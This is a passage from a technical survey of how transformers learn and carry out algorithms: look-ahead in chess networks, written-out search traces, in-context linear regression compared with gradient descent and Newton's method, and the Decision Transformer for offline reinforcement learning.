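The standard was generous, since a model only had to clearly beat chance for one number of branches. Even so, a huge increase in size added only a few steps. Larger models handled many branches much better, so scale helped more with the breadth of the search than with its depth. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and its result is a lower bound because OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for it.

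Models could carry out longer searches than they could learn directly, so the main obstacle was learning the search. Every model fine-tuned on branches of six, seven or eight steps did no better than chance, but GPT-4o fine-tuned on shorter branches beat chance at eight steps. Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the path backward from the goal, and these models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

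### Predicting the results of a chess search

Chess engines usually combine a neural network that evaluates positions with a program that searches possible continuations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a transformer could play without the search program. They collected 10 million games between people on the website Lichess. They then used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, searching for up to 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single machine about 24 years to compute.

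The largest transformer had 270 million weights and 16 layers. Given a position and a possible move, it learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To play, it evaluated each legal move in a separate forward pass and picked the one with the highest predicted chance.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
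| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

On the Elo scale used for these ratings, a player rated 412 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent of the points in their games. The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost positions, programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and ratings from the two groups may not be comparable.

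Memorizing positions cannot explain these results. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, and almost every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before.

Some of the failures occur because the model receives only the current position, not the earlier moves. It cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. When it is winning easily, many moves have a predicted chance of winning near 100 percent, and it may switch between several winning plans without completing any of them. The researchers added a check for repetitions and, in overwhelmingly won positions, let Stockfish choose among the model's top five moves. The Lichess ratings therefore partly reflect this small amount of outside help.

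Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the transformer has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. Their tests measure only its outputs, however, and a network could predict the results of a search by recognizing patterns on the board. With the total number of weights held constant, puzzle accuracy was 55 percent with two layers and 81 percent with 16, and did not improve further with 32. This may mean that computation builds up across layers, but deeper networks could also be better at recognizing patterns.

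Adapting the transformer's design to chess also matters. Ruoss and colleagues report that the transformers in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) outperform their own models of similar size while using less computation.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Researchers have to examine the network itself to distinguish look-ahead from pattern recognition. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero, a 15-layer transformer with 109 million weights. The network was trained on the results of searches by an earlier version, but in these experiments it chose each move in one forward pass. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could test what it stores at a particular square.

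The experiment used 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information at h4 should affect its choice of the first move.

In the first test, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They ran the original position through Leela and replaced the vector at one square with the vector from the changed position. Doing this at the target square of the third move, in layer 10, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For the most sensitive of the 61 squares with no special role, the average reduction was 0.55, which would turn 50 percent into 37 percent.

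The researchers also found an attention head in layer 12 that often moves information from the target square of the third move to that of the first. Removing this one connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the paths of knights, bishops or rooks. When they blocked these heads from using information at the third move's target square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested.

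Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier, on the network's internal vectors. It predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights. This result shows only that the vectors contain information about the third move, and the evidence that Leela uses it to choose a move comes from the interventions.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that probably require look-ahead and that Leela solves, so the positions are not typical. In 83 percent of the puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the first move ended, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The researchers also followed a single line of play, so their results do not show that the network compares alternative lines, as a full search would.

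*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The effects grew weaker with distance, and the seventh move seemed near the limit. They also depended strongly on which moves ended on the same square. Cruz then examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves that Leela rated about equally. Disrupting information about the third move in one line often made the network favor the first move of the other. This suggests that Leela compares alternatives, though Cruz could not determine whether it was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

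Leela's look-ahead does not always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted Leela's internal vectors after each layer into a choice of move. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead was still working, but something later in the network overrode it.

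The correct moves were mostly checks and captures, often as part of a sacrifice. In 68 percent of cases, the network played a quiet move instead. Its late layers increasingly favored safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the internal vectors to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. The training objective did not cause the errors, since the search that produces Leela's training targets would have put, on average, 93 percent of the weight on the correct move.

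The late layers are still useful in general. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off after different layers, adding just the last layer raised the rating from 1670 to 2268. A preference for safe moves probably helps in most games but leads to the wrong move in some puzzles.

### Writing out a search

Writing out intermediate steps removes the fixed limit on how many steps a model can take. In a depth-first search, for example, a program follows one branch until it ends, then returns to the most recent node with an unexplored branch. A model that writes down each node it visits only has to choose the next one.

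Saparov and colleagues found that three layers were enough for this task at every graph size they tested, but the task became harder to learn as graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but more total computation. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search and apply it to new graphs. The proof assumes carefully constructed training traces and an idealized form of gradient descent. It also assigns each node its own coordinates in the vectors, so a network of fixed width can handle graphs only up to a fixed size.

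With more layers, a transformer can look further ahead before writing each step. Ma and Sojoudi showed how a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can check 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead before choosing a branch, which is two steps with three layers and 33 with eight.

In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to write out the steps of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A\* keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. In a small maze with the start at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0), the estimate at the start is 1 + 2 = 3. The trace records every cell that A\* adds to the list and every cell it explores, with both step counts, and ends with the path.

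The researchers compared models trained on these traces with models trained only on problems and shortest paths. The trace models did better with little training data and on larger mazes, even when they had far fewer weights. They reproduced traces of thousands of tokens without error for over 90 percent of test mazes.

The advantage was smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. Among models with 45 million weights, those trained on traces found the shortest solution to 90.8 percent of new puzzles, compared with 86.8 percent for those trained on solutions alone. A solution-only model with 757 million weights reached 92.2 percent.

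Lehnert and colleagues then had the small trace model write 32 attempts at each training puzzle. If the shortest attempt ended in an optimal solution and was shorter than the original trace, it replaced that trace in the training data. After three rounds, the resulting model, Searchformer, found optimal solutions to 93.7 percent of test puzzles, and its traces were on average 26.8 percent shorter than those of A*. Searchformer no longer imitated A* exactly, but the shorter traces do not make it faster than A* on a computer, because every token requires a forward pass.

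In all this work, researchers supplied the search algorithm, just as they had supplied the intermediate steps for parity. The test puzzles were about as hard as the training puzzles, so the experiment does not show that the model can carry out searches much longer than those it trained on. Lehnert and colleagues note that traces may grow exponentially with the length of the solution, which makes training compute-intensive. *Dualformer* (2024) trained a model on randomized traces so that it could answer with or without writing out a search. In one example maze, the model found the shortest path when it wrote out the search but gave a longer path when it answered directly.

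A correct path at the end of a trace does not prove that the written search produced it. *Position* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on A* traces for mazes and replaced a growing share with incorrect ones. Accuracy was high when the traces were all correct or all incorrect, and dipped only when the two were mixed. Some of the benefit of training on traces may therefore come from something other than the search steps they record.

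## Linear regression from examples in the prompt

A learning algorithm takes a set of examples and produces a rule for new inputs, whereas sorting and addition each turn one problem into one answer. In linear regression, the rule has the form y = w·x, and the algorithm looks for the coefficients w that best fit the examples. Language models can learn in context, so their forward pass may carry out a learning algorithm. Researchers have studied this mostly in small transformers trained on regression, where they can calculate the best possible answer. The prompt supplies the correct outputs, so the model does not have to learn by trial and error.

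### A new function in every prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, drew 20 random coefficients and a series of random inputs, each with 20 numbers, for every prompt. They used the coefficients to compute an output y for each input x, and wrote the prompt as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The model had to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. It had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, and it trained on 32 million of these prompts and no text.

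The standard method for this problem is ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Without noise, 20 examples are enough to determine 20 coefficients, so the error of least squares falls to zero. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1. With fewer than 20 examples, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly. Least squares then picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, and the transformer's predictions were close to the ones that set gives.

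The model could not have done this by finding a similar function in its training data. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the closest of the 32 million training functions would give an error of about 0.2. A second model, trained on only 10,000 different functions, had a similar error to the first on new functions, although its closest training function would have given an error of about 0.5.

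The researchers started training on easier problems, with all but five of the input numbers set to zero, and gradually brought in the rest. With 20 coefficients, this mainly saved time. With 50, the loss barely fell in 500,000 steps without the easier problems, but came close to the optimum with them.

Garg and colleagues then changed the prompts without retraining the model. Least squares would have no error in any of these cases:

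| Change to the prompt | Error after 40 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Inputs vary in only 10 of 20 dimensions | 0.0006 |
| Each input number keeps the same sign in all examples, but not in the final input | 0.004 |
| Coefficients three times as large | 0.03 |
| Inputs three times as large | 0.58 |
| Inputs one third as large | 0.30 |

The third row is evidence against the model looking up the most similar examples, because the final input is unlike all of them. The last two rows show that the model had not fully learned least squares, which works at any scale. The model's method was accurate only for inputs of roughly the size it had trained on.

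The researchers also trained separate transformers on other kinds of functions, including decision trees and linear functions with only three nonzero coefficients. A decision tree reaches an output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. The usual method for these linear functions is Lasso, a form of regression that favors solutions with many zero coefficients.

| Functions | Examples | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
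|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 3 of 20 coefficients nonzero | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision trees with four levels of questions | 100 | 0.12 | 0.31 (XGBoost) |
| Neural networks with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (training such a network on the examples) |

The result for trees partly reflects what the transformer had learned about this family of trees. Every branch in these trees depended on whether a number was positive. XGBoost, a general-purpose program that combines many trees, had an error of 0.62 on the raw inputs and 0.31 when the researchers gave it only their signs. The transformer had trained on millions of such trees, so it could also use regularities that XGBoost had no information about.

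### A gradient step in one attention layer

These results show that a trained transformer can fit a function in one forward pass, but not how. One candidate method is gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the network itself. Applied to the N examples in a prompt, one step changes the regression coefficients by

Δw = (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ

where η is the step size. If w starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after one step is

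(η/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ·x) yᵢ

This is a weighted sum of the example outputs, where each weight measures how well an example's input matches the new input. Attention computes the same kind of sum but first passes the weights through a softmax.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, removed the softmax from an attention layer and chose weights that make the layer compute one step of gradient descent on linear regression. Each token holds an input x and its output y. The queries and keys copy x, the values copy −y, and a final multiplication by η/N sets the step size. The layer adds the result to the y entry of every token. For the examples, this leaves the part of y that the updated coefficients do not yet explain. The new input's y entry starts at 0 and becomes minus the prediction, so flipping its sign gives the prediction.

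Suppose the prompt has two examples of the function y = 2x, namely x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and asks for the output at x = 3. With η = 0.2, gradient descent changes w from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so it predicts 3. The attention layer multiplies 3 by each example's input to get weights of 3 and 6. The weighted sum of the outputs is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and a tenth of that is also 3. A second layer with the same weights performs a second step:

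| | y entry for x = 1 | y entry for x = 2 | y entry for x = 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |

The correct answer is 6, and each layer halves the remaining error. The layers update the data rather than the coefficient w, so w never appears as a separate number.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single layer of this kind on problems with ten coefficients and ten examples. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size, and the errors of both grew in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. The trained weights themselves also matched the designed ones after a simple rescaling, and a network using the average of the two sets had the same loss. These results fit a proof by Ahn and colleagues, which *Context Collapse* (2026)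 summarizes, that a simplified linear transformer with the best possible weights performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales the gradient.

The match with gradient descent was looser in networks closer to ordinary transformers. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could reproduce these networks' behavior with GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for directions in which they vary more. For five layers, they had to tune ten parameters, and averaging the trained weights with the designed ones now raised the loss. A single layer with one softmax head could not match a gradient step, though two heads can approximate the step if one head's output is subtracted from the other's.

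Prompts normally hold each input x and its output y in separate tokens. In a two-layer network trained on such prompts, the first layer appeared to copy each output next to its input, and the whole network performed as well as one step of gradient descent.

### Different estimators at different depths

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared trained transformers with several textbook methods. One was ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ for large coefficients:

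w = (S + λI)⁻¹ Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ, where S = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

With λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares. In the example above, S is 1 + 4 = 5 and the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ is 10, so least squares gives w = 10/5 = 2. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives w = 10/6 and predicts 5 instead of 6. Shrinking the coefficients this way helps when the outputs are noisy. If the noise has variance σ² and the coefficients have variance τ² around zero, setting λ to σ²/τ² gives the lowest possible expected error.

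A 16-layer transformer trained without noise closely matched least squares. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the data, the ridge penalty that best described the model's predictions rose with the noise and was always the optimal one. Among models of different depths, those with one layer were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

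The large models' near-optimal predictions are weak evidence of how they compute them, because training pushes any network that trains well enough toward such predictions, whatever method it uses. Akyürek and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the network's internal vectors. The probes recovered the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ at around layer 7 and the coefficients at around layer 12, the same order as in the formula. The network stored these quantities in a more complicated form than the researchers' hand-designed transformers did. As with the chess probes, these results do not show that the network uses the information.

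### Faster than gradient descent

The predictions of successive layers give more evidence about the transformer's method. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up of Garg and colleagues and trained a separate output for every layer of a 12-layer transformer. For each layer, they then looked for the number of steps of a known algorithm that gave the most similar predictions.

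They compared gradient descent with an iterative form of Newton's method, which improves an estimate M of the inverse of S:

M ← 2M − MSM

In the two-example problem, the exact inverse is 0.2. If M starts at 0.1, both methods first predict 3, but they soon separate:

| Successive predictions | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 3.00 | 4.50 | 5.25 | 5.63 | 5.81 |
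| Newton's method | 3.00 | 4.50 | 5.63 | 5.98 | 6.00 |

Gradient descent halves the error with each iteration, while Newton's method squares the relative error, taking it from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. Newton's method can do this because each iteration multiplies the current matrix by itself, much as layers multiply adjacency matrices to find longer paths in a graph.

Between layers 3 and 9, each transformer layer improved the predictions about as much as three Newton iterations. To match the transformer, gradient descent would have needed a number of steps that grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers improved the predictions as much as hundreds of steps. The difference was clearest when Fu and colleagues drew inputs with 100 times more variance in some directions than in others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still matched 21 Newton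 iterations, as it had on ordinary inputs.

Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can perform k iterations of Newton's method, using a modified form of attention. Giannou, Yang and colleagues showed in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) that attention without softmax can perform one iteration in two layers. Neither design explains how one layer of a trained transformer could make as much progress as three iterations.

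Fu and colleagues do not claim that the network runs this particular algorithm, since another method that uses curvature fitted about as well. In a later version of their paper, they also noted that Vladymyrov and colleagues found a variant of gradient descent that approximates the inverse implicitly and converges as fast as Newton's method. The experiment therefore rules out plain gradient descent for these deeper models, but not every gradient-based method.

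### Whether the match shows gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that transformers trained to predict the next token learn from their prompts by gradient-based optimization. Their evidence covers much less than this, and they expected the hypothesis to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. The main objection is that a trained network could run a different algorithm, even if a transformer can be given weights that implement gradient-based optimization and the trained network's outputs match that method's.

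Methods that agree on typical prompts can also differ on unusual ones. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites earlier work on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a prompt designed to cause large errors. In that work, attacks that succeeded on a transformer trained for regression often failed on classical algorithms, and even on transformers trained from other random starting weights. This suggests that the systems don't all run the same algorithm, since they would then be expected to share its weaknesses.

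Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguished two claims. The weaker claim is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger claim is that language models trained on ordinary text learn in context this way on any task. The hand-designed weights support only the weaker claim, which is about what transformers can express. The regression experiments don't establish the stronger claim either, because their models were trained only on sequences of inputs and outputs.

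Shen and colleagues tested the stronger claim on LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, with four text classification datasets. They put up to eight examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples, then compared each version's ten most likely tokens. The two versions shared fewer of these tokens than two prompts with the same examples in a different order. On a dataset of news topics, fine-tuning reached 42 percent accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69 percent. In-context learning achieved comparable accuracy with far fewer examples.

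Shen and colleagues' second argument concerns the order of the examples. A gradient step that averages over all the examples gives the same result in any order, but reordering them changed LLaMA's predictions. Some forms of gradient descent do depend on order because they process examples one at a time, including the version that Akyürek and colleagues designed. Shen and colleagues tested two such forms and found that in-context learning was much more sensitive to order than either.

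Their third argument is weaker because counting zeros in LLaMA's query and key matrices cannot rule the mechanism out. The weights that von Oswald and colleagues designed would require over 99.99 percent of the entries in these matrices to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. But the attention scores depend only on the product of the two matrices, and many pairs of matrices without zeros have the same product.

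The fine-tuning comparison also doesn't match the hypothesis exactly. The hypothesis concerns a small implicit model that exists only in the internal vectors, while Shen and colleagues updated either the whole network or one matrix in a single layer. They could not search every part of the network for a better match, and they concede that a claim about all tasks and all language models may be too strong to be a fair target. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. So the evidence for gradient descent is strong for a single linear layer trained on regression, but much weaker for language models.

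### How many functions the training data must contain

In most of these experiments, every training prompt used a new function, whereas ordinary training data contain a limited range of tasks. A model that does well on those tasks may fail on others. Raventós, Paul and colleagues fixed the number of functions in training and tested the models on new ones in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Their main experiments used functions with eight coefficients, up to 16 noisy examples per prompt and an eight-layer transformer.

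With a fixed list of training functions, the lowest possible training loss comes from a method that considers only the functions on the list. It averages their coefficients, and gives each function a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²)

Suppose the list contains only y = x and y = 4x, and the noise variance σ² is 0.25. The two earlier examples of y = 2x give total squared errors of 5 for the first function and 20 for the second. Their weights are proportional to e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻⁴⁰, so practically all the weight goes to y = x, and the prediction for x = 3 is 3. Ridge regression with λ = 0.25 is not limited to the list and predicts 5.7, close to the correct answer of 6.

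With up to about 64 training functions, the transformers behaved like the method restricted to those functions. They were nearly optimal on the training functions and poor on new ones. As the number of training functions grew, the transformers' predictions moved toward ridge regression, and they did much better on new functions than the restricted method.

To test whether this change was gradual or had a real threshold, Raventós and colleagues gave the models more training prompts without adding functions. Below the threshold, with up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) functions, the extra training brought the models closer to the list method and made them worse at new tasks. Above it, from 2¹⁵ (32,768) functions upward, the extra training brought them closer to ridge regression, even though the list method would have given a lower training loss.

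The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴ with 8 coefficients, 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of functions needed to cover the space of possible coefficients, which grows exponentially. A smaller four-layer model had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹², and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

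Garg and colleagues' model did well on new functions after training on only 10,000, which seems low for functions with 20 coefficients. This can be consistent with the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. When they trained the smaller model on too few functions, it first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. A model trained on fewer functions than the threshold can still do well on new ones if training ends early enough.

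### Competition between memorizing and generalizing

Grokking happens in the reverse order. In modular addition, memorizing has no advantage on the training data, but in the regression experiments the list method has the lower training loss, so long training can favor it.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same pattern in linear regression, classification, and predicting the color of the next ball drawn from an urn. The urn task simplifies an earlier set-up by Park and colleagues, in which transformers predicted sequences from Markov chains, where each symbol depends only on the one before it. Park and colleagues called the two competing strategies retrieval and inference.

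For each task, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the predictions of a memorizing method, which allows for only the training tasks, and a generalizing method, which allows for every task the training set could have contained. They then measured which method each transformer resembled more at different points in training. Models trained on few tasks memorized, while those trained on many generalized. Models trained on an intermediate number generalized at first and memorized later.

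They explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A memorized list fits the training data better, but it gets longer with every task, while the general rule stays the same size. Early in training, the small gain in accuracy does not make up for the list's length. As evidence accumulates, the gain begins to outweigh the length, and the model shifts toward memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues expressed this as a formula that treats the model's output as a weighted average of the two methods' outputs. With only three fitted parameters and no access to the network's weights, the formula predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training almost perfectly, including in conditions they had not used for fitting.

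Raventós and colleagues called the behavior above their threshold non-Bayesian because the models departed from the best predictions for their training tasks. In the newer account, this departure is rational for a learner that is penalized for complexity. The account also fits the effect of model size, if larger networks can store long lists with a smaller penalty. It describes the models' outputs but does not identify the circuits that compute the two strategies.

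It is not known whether models above the threshold would also memorize with enough training. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time until memorization takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) suggests that this time becomes infinite at a finite number of tasks. In its Markov chain experiments, the delay between learning the general rule and outperforming it by memorizing grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains in training. On this estimate, going from 5,000 to 6,000 chains would make the delay four times as long, and a model trained on more than about 7,000 would never switch to memorization. The paper presents this limit as a hypothesis and extrapolates the figure from one set-up.

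## How the Decision Transformer works and what its first experiments found

In the regression experiments, every example in the prompt came with its correct output. Records of behavior provide only rewards as feedback, which measure how well an action turned out but don't identify the best action. Most reinforcement learning methods therefore estimate the value of states or actions, or improve a policy by trial and error. The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead uses ordinary supervised learning to predict each recorded action from the recent trajectory and the return that followed. To get good behavior, a user then sets a high target return.

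### Earlier work with returns as inputs

Standard methods predict rewards from states and actions. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed the reverse: a network that takes the desired reward and a time limit as inputs and outputs actions. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a working algorithm and explained it with a tiny environment. In state s₀, action a₁ earns 2 points and leads to s₁, where action a₃ loses 1 point. Action a₂ in s₀ earns 1 point and ends the episode. A record of every possible attempt gives this table:

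| State | Desired return | Number of steps | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 1 | a₁ |
| s₀ | 1 | 1 | a₂ |
| s₀ | 1 | 2 | a₁ |
| s₁ | −1 | 1 | a₃ |

In larger environments, a neural network replaces the table, so that it can also respond to combinations missing from the records.

Kumar, Peng and Levine developed a very similar method at the same time in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019). They pointed out that a mediocre attempt is a perfect example of how to get a mediocre return, so every recorded attempt can serve as training data. Both groups alternated between training on past episodes and collecting new ones with high target returns. Both got better results when the target multiplied signals inside the network than when it was another input number, which a network can easily ignore. Kumar and colleagues reported that a significant gap remained between their method and the best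 reinforcement learning algorithms.

### Training and acting

Chen and colleagues applied the idea to offline reinforcement learning and used a GPT-type transformer. They wrote each trajectory as a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

If an episode has rewards of 2, 0 and 3, its returns-to-go are 5, 3 and 3. A separate linear layer turns each of the three kinds of token into a vector, and images first go through a small vision network. The model also learns a vector for each time step and adds it to all three tokens from that step. Its input covers only the latest K steps, or 3K tokens.

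At each state token, the model predicts the action that followed. For continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, the loss is the mean squared error:

loss = (1/K) Σₜ ‖aₜ − âₜ‖²

Here âₜ is the action predicted from the tokens up to sₜ, which include the return-to-go Rₜ but not the action aₜ. For discrete actions, such as the buttons in a video game, the loss is the same as for predicting words. The loss does not include states or returns, because predicting them did not improve performance.

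To act, the system repeats four steps:

1. It starts with a target return, which the user chooses, and the first state.
2. The transformer predicts an action, and the system carries it out.
3. The environment produces a reward and a new state.
4. The system subtracts the reward from the target, adds the new tokens to the input and returns to step 2.

With a target of 5 and a first reward of 2, the next return-to-go is 3.

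This procedure avoids a common source of instability. Dynamic programming trains value estimates on other value estimates, so errors can spread from state to state. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick actions whose value the network overestimates. The Decision Transformer instead trains on recorded actions, which stay fixed, and never maximizes a learned estimate.

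Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that the model doesn't need the full sequence of returns-to-go. The difference between two successive returns-to-go is a reward the agent has already received. If past rewards add nothing to what past states and actions reveal about the current situation, only the latest return-to-go matters. They therefore removed the returns from the sequence and used the latest one to adjust the final vector before the action prediction. This cut the input for K timesteps from 3K to 2K tokens and improved scores on simulated robots.

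### From random walks to a shortest path

Chen and colleagues illustrated the method with the search for a shortest path in a graph with one-way edges. Each step costs one point until the walker reaches the goal, so the return-to-go is minus the number of steps left. The training data are random walks. Suppose the goal is G and there are three walks:

- A → B → D → C → G
- D → B → C → G
- A → B → A → B → D → C → G

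The table lists every return-to-go recorded at three of the nodes, with the walker's next node in brackets.

| Node | Recorded returns-to-go | Best | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 (B), −6 (B), −4 (B) | −4 | B |
| B | −3 (D), −2 (C), −5 (A), −3 (D) | −2 | C |
| C | −1 (G), −1 (G), −1 (G) | −1 | G |

Following the best recorded return at every node gives A → B → C → G. This path takes three steps, although no walk in the data got from A to G in fewer than four. Behavior cloning would go from B to D half the time.

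In this experiment, the transformer predicted the returns-to-go as well as the actions, so nobody had to know the length of the shortest path in advance. Following these predictions alone would reproduce the random walks, so Chen and colleagues favored short paths by multiplying the predicted probability of each return by (11 − k)¹⁰, where k is the number of steps the return implies and the longest walk has 10 steps. For the four recorded visits to B, this raises the probability of the two-step route from 25 to 61 percent.

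The small example assumes that the model treats all visits to B alike. But a transformer also reads the history. If the return-to-go at A was −4 and the reward was −1, the consistent return-to-go at B is −3, which leads to D. In the paper's other experiments, the user sets the target. A target of −3 at A would become −2 at B and lead to C, but the model would have to respond sensibly to a return that no walk from A had achieved.

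The experiment used a random graph of 20 nodes and 1,000 random walks of ten steps each. The model's paths were almost as short as the best possible ones. Most matched a segment of a training walk, while 15.8 percent combined parts of different walks, which researchers call stitching. Later work questioned how well the Decision Transformer does this. Training and testing used the same graph, so the model learned routes through that graph rather than a method for finding paths in new ones.

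### The Trajectory Transformer

At about the same time, *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer, trained on the same kind of data. It predicts states and rewards as well as actions, so it can estimate the results of a series of actions. It uses these estimates to search for a good series, instead of taking a target return as input.

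The model sorts the possible values of each number in a state or action into 100 bins, then gives each number its own token. For a robot with 11 state numbers and 3 action numbers, one time step takes 16 tokens, including the reward and the return-to-go, compared with three in the Decision Transformer. The choice of bins can greatly affect the score. On one dataset, equal-width bins scored 40.8, while bins holding equal shares of the data scored 95.0.

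To choose an action, the system uses beam search, a method from language generation that extends many partial sequences at once and keeps only the best. It keeps up to 256 candidate plans, looks up to 15 steps ahead, and ranks plans by their predicted rewards plus predicted return-to-go. It carries out the first action of the best plan and then plans again. Janner and colleagues supplied the search procedure, so the transformer only had to learn to predict. Planning could take several seconds per action, which is too slow for most real-time control.

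In mazes where the only reward comes at the goal, the predicted returns gave too little information to guide the search. Janner and colleagues replaced them with value estimates from dynamic programming. This combination averaged 84.0 on five maze datasets, compared with 63.2 for the method that produced the value estimates.

### Atari games

Chen and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer on four Atari games. They trained it on 500,000 steps of play, 1 percent of what a Q-learning agent had recorded while it learned. Q-learning is a form of dynamic programming that estimates the value of each action in each state. They mainly compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a version for offline data that keeps its estimates low for actions the data do not support.

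In the table, a score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional player. The Decision Transformer and cloning scores are averages over three training runs.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning all data | Cloning the top 10% | Decision Transformer, one step of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 | 73.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 | 13.6 |
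| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

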